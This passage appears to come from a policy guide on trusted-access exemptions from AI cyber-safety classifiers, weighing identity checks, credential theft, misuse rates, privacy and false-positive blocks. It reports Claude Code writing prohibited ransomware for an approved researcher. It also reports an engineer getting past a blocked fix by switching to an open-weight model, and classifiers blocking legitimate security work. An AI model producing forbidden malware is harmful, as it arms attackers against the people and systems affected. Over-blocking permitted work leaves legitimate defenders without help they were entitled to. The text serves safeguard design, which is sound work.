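The cap on users limits the first two risks. If thieves have an independent 1% chance of getting into each account in a year, their chance of getting into at least one is 22% with 25 accounts, 53% with 75, and over 99% with 500. If an organisation on Anthropic's developer platform exceeds its cap, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

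Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. A thief who steals a seven-day key at a random moment can use it for three and a half days on average, unless someone cancels it first. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes a replacement for such keys, in which a customer's own login system confirms a program's identity and Anthropic issues the program a token that expires within minutes. Anthropic has also paid outside firms to watch black markets for leaked credentials, partly because it exempted some vetted users from its classifiers in 2025.

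Login controls don't stop insiders, because insiders are who they claim to be. The operator has to examine what they do, which is the main reason Anthropic stores data from participants in its cyber programme. Most customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock can't join the programme yet, because Bedrock doesn't support human review of automated flags.

Anthropic considers an applicant's employer as well as the applicant's identity to prevent users from passing access on. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, because it sees a higher risk that they will pass on the capabilities or use them for other purposes. It also considers whether a government could force the organisation to hand over its access.

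OpenAI may already have approved some users by mistake. It found what it calls a technical issue in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts, and asked those users to apply again under current requirements. It didn't explain the fault in its notice, or say how many people had lost access or whether anyone had misused it. The fault may have let in people who didn't qualify, or it may only have left some users' records incomplete.

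In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026), a security researcher reports a different weakness. Anthropic approved the researcher for dual-use work a few days after the researcher applied in April 2026, on the condition that ransomware remained prohibited. Claude Code, using Opus 4.7, still wrote ransomware. The researcher thought the vetting "wasn't exactly robust".

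The post includes no test of the same request before approval, so the exemption may not have caused the failure. It also doesn't show that the ransomware worked. But the person was who they claimed to be and had a legitimate profession, so stricter identity checks would not have helped. Operators need a separate guardrail for forbidden requests, and should test it on both exempt and ordinary accounts.

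The same researcher compares these programmes with the checks banks run on customers. Banks confirm customers' identities, learn their normal activity, and watch high-risk customers more closely. The comparison is useful because banks keep monitoring accounts after opening them. The researcher isn't sure whether AI companies adopted similar checks for safety or to protect themselves in court, and they may have done so for both reasons.

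### Measuring the loss of protection

To evaluate an exemption for trusted users, the team needs to know how often the wrong people gain access to exempt accounts and how much harm they do before someone stops them. Replaying known attacks works as a test for phrase exceptions, but here it would show only that an exempt account can do what the operator meant to allow.

Suppose an exemption spares a security analyst five wrong blocks a day, 250 working days a year. At the earlier figure of 10 units of harm per wrong block, it prevents 12,500 units a year. Suppose also that a misused account produces 20 harmful answers a day for five days, all of which the ordinary guardrail would have stopped. At 1,000 units each, that is 100,000 units of harm. The exemption is then worthwhile if fewer than 12.5% of exempted accounts are misused each year.

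The break-even misuse rate depends heavily on the assumed harm and on how quickly the operator detects misuse. If each harmful answer does 100,000 units of harm instead of 1,000, the rate drops to 0.125%, or one account in 800. At that level of harm, detecting misuse after one day instead of five raises the rate fivefold, to one account in 160.

Rates this low are hard to confirm. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 800, an operator would have to check about 2,400 accounts for a year and find no misuse, and even that assumes its reviewers would recognise every case.

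As with phrase exceptions, the operator can keep the ordinary guardrail running in monitor mode on exempt accounts. Reviewers can then compare the requests it flags with the work the user described in her application. A malware analyst who asks for help breaking into a hospital network would stand out.

Providers could publish how many accounts they have approved, how many they have closed for misuse and how long the misuse lasted. This would reveal little to attackers and let outsiders judge whether the checks work.

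### Delay, documents and privacy

./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a blog post by a software engineer, contains many of the objections. Claude Code had found a security flaw in the engineer's own product that needed a one-line fix when a safeguard stopped the work. The engineer knew about the Cyber Verification Program but objected to waiting several business days, submitting an identity document and giving up any exemption from data retention, all without a guarantee of approval.

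Even a two-day wait for a decision can make an exemption useless to a team in the middle of a break-in. Anthropic has shortened the target review time for its lowest tier, but it tells applicants for Red Team Access that high demand has pushed reviews beyond the two-week target. After approval, customers who use Claude through a cloud provider wait about five more business days for access to Mythos. Security teams can reduce the problem by applying before they need access, but someone who discovers a flaw unexpectedly won't have applied in advance.

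Identity documents carry a different risk, because people can't replace their faces or dates of birth after a leak. The engineer doesn't trust the company to keep the documents safe. OpenAI justifies identity-based access by saying it helps put powerful tools "in the right hands", which is a reason to check identity but doesn't address the risk of leaks. Identity checks also burden independent researchers more than teams. Anthropic asks for details of the organisation and the applicant, so one employee's documents may be enough for a whole team, while every independent researcher has to provide her own.

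The complaint about privacy was more accurate earlier in the year. Anthropic's April 2026 application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations with a zero-data-retention agreement, under which Anthropic doesn't keep their prompts. Anthropic now lets some of them join and keep that agreement. For others, it is developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which store the data in cloud storage that the customer controls and by default leave any human review to the customer.

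Anthropic says this gives customers the same privacy as zero retention while still detecting misuse. That is plausible for an honest company with one dishonest employee. If the company itself is responsible for the misuse, its staff are unlikely to report what they find, and Anthropic has to rely on its automated checks. The system was also not yet generally available in early December, so it didn't help applicants who needed privacy then.

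### Small teams and refused applicants

Only organisations can apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access, so a penetration tester who works alone can't get it, however good her record. If she founded a company, it would have to wait a year and employ a second certified tester, unless it had an accreditation or similar proof. Individuals can't apply for OpenAI's Red tier either.

Anthropic says it wants to get these capabilities to defenders "as widely as we responsibly can". It offers individuals Defense Access, and it makes a real concession to small firms without accreditations by accepting alternative evidence. Unlike members of larger teams, a lone tester has no colleagues who can notice misuse. This is a reasonable argument for monitoring individuals more closely, but a weaker one for excluding all of them.

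Exemptions can also depend on location, so a defender who proves her identity and purpose may still not get one because of the country she is in. In September, only some US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, though Anthropic said it was working with the government to add others in the US and abroad. Daybreak isn't available in every region either.

OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. As with block messages, a provider could at least tell an honest applicant what kind of evidence was missing, such as proof of employment, without revealing how it detects false documents.

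Some applicants shouldn't need an exemption. Anthropic tells customers that they can review code and patch known problems without joining the programme. If the engineer asked only for a one-line fix, the block was a classifier error, and Anthropic should fix the classifier instead of asking for proof of identity. If the request included proving that an attacker could exploit the flaw, Anthropic would treat it as Defense Access work. The post isn't detailed enough to tell which it was.

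An operator with a verification programme may also feel less pressure to fix its false positives, because it can tell anyone who complains to apply. To avoid this, it should keep counting wrong blocks among unverified users, since many people with legitimate needs may never apply.

### Criminals with other models

The engineer also argues that the restrictions don't stop criminals, who use models without safeguards instead. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and people have modified some of these models to remove refusals. The engineer switched to GLM 5.3, an open-weight model hosted in Europe, and used it to confirm the flaw, help fix it and check the repair.

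Anthropic's safeguard probably prevented very little harm in this case. If a freely available model could confirm the flaw, an attacker could have used that model too. Anthropic also lost a customer's task to a competitor.

The argument doesn't extend to everything the strongest models can do. If Mythos can find or exploit flaws that no unguarded model can, restricting it still hinders attackers. How much it hinders them depends on the gap between the models, which changes with each release. A provider would therefore need to repeat the comparison regularly and drop restrictions on work that open models do equally well.

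In February, OpenAI predicted that many capable cyber models, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available, and cited this as a reason to give defenders early access. This is a good argument for trusted access over blocking everyone, but it also means that any legitimate defender who is kept waiting or turned down is at a disadvantage against attackers who don't need permission.

The engineer asks why using an AI model should require an identity check when buying a kitchen knife doesn't. One difference is scale, since a single account can run many attacks at once, but that applies mainly to the most dangerous tasks. According to Anthropic, even high-risk techniques, such as gaining extra privileges on a computer, are part of security professionals' daily work. Tiered checks make more sense than a single barrier because the case for checking identity is much stronger for attacks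 on power grids than for ordinary code repair.

### Blocks after approval

Both companies warn approved users to expect further blocks. Some of these blocks are correct because the task is still forbidden or belongs to a higher tier, and others are classifier errors. Many may happen because nobody has switched the exemption on.

On Anthropic's Enterprise plans and developer platform, approval has no effect until an administrator assigns it to a role or workspace. In Daybreak, an organisation's administrator has to enable it, and changes to an API project can take 15 minutes to apply. A user with the right approval may also be signed in to the wrong organisation. If an approved user is still blocked, a reviewer should rule out these causes first.

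Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an approval letter from September, explains how to appeal a block. The user first checks that she is using the approved organisation, then that her task isn't on the prohibited list. If both are true, she can report the block through a false-positive form, and Anthropic promises to review it. The letter gives no deadline for the review, which matters to someone who joined the programme because blocks were interrupting her work.

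OpenAI asks approved users to send its support team the exact message, the time, the request ID and a short description of the task without confidential details. If the model or classifier caused the problem, a fix for all users may take much longer than the appeal.

Users can also lose an exemption. OpenAI withdraws individual access if the account no longer has a qualifying security key. A user who restores the key has to verify her identity again, and OpenAI may turn her down. Some members of business workspaces can't enrol in an account-security feature that OpenAI requires them to use, and have to ask the support team for help. Before changing its login rules, a provider should check that every approved user can follow them.

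### What a smaller company can copy

A smaller company that runs its own guardrail can usually exempt employees without asking for passports, because its login system already identifies them and their managers know what they work on. The company can adopt most other features of the larger programmes.

Suppose a company of 200 people has a guardrail that blocks questions about malware, but its six security analysts ask such questions every day. The company creates a role for the analysts and a separate project for their work. In that project, it puts only the malware rule in monitor mode, so the rules against leaking passwords and customer data still block requests. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* describes the same principle, with grants that apply only to the workspaces an administrator selects.

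The analysts' exemption should not apply to the default project, where people may put work without thinking about it. Neither Anthropic's developer platform nor OpenAI's allows looser cyber safeguards in the default workspace or project. Customer traffic should also stay out of the exempted project, or a customer might get the exemption by accident.

The grant could expire after 90 days, or earlier if an analyst changes jobs. Someone outside the team can review a sample of the logged requests each month. With only six analysts, the reviewer can ask them directly about any requests that don't fit their work. For automated jobs, short-lived credentials are safer than a permanent key that several people share.

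The company's own exemption has no effect on its provider's guardrail. If the analysts use Claude, for example, they may also need Anthropic's approval. On Anthropic's Team plan, that approval loosens the safeguards for every employee, not just the six analysts. To limit the approval to the analysts, the company could apply from an account on Anthropic's developer platform and assign the approval to their workspace.

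Exempting customers is harder because the company knows less about them. It can often rely on an existing contract, a company e-mail address and a named administrator who is responsible for the other users. If the work is dangerous enough to require photo ID, the company also has to store the IDs securely. A small company may be better off leaving that kind of work to a provider with a verification programme.
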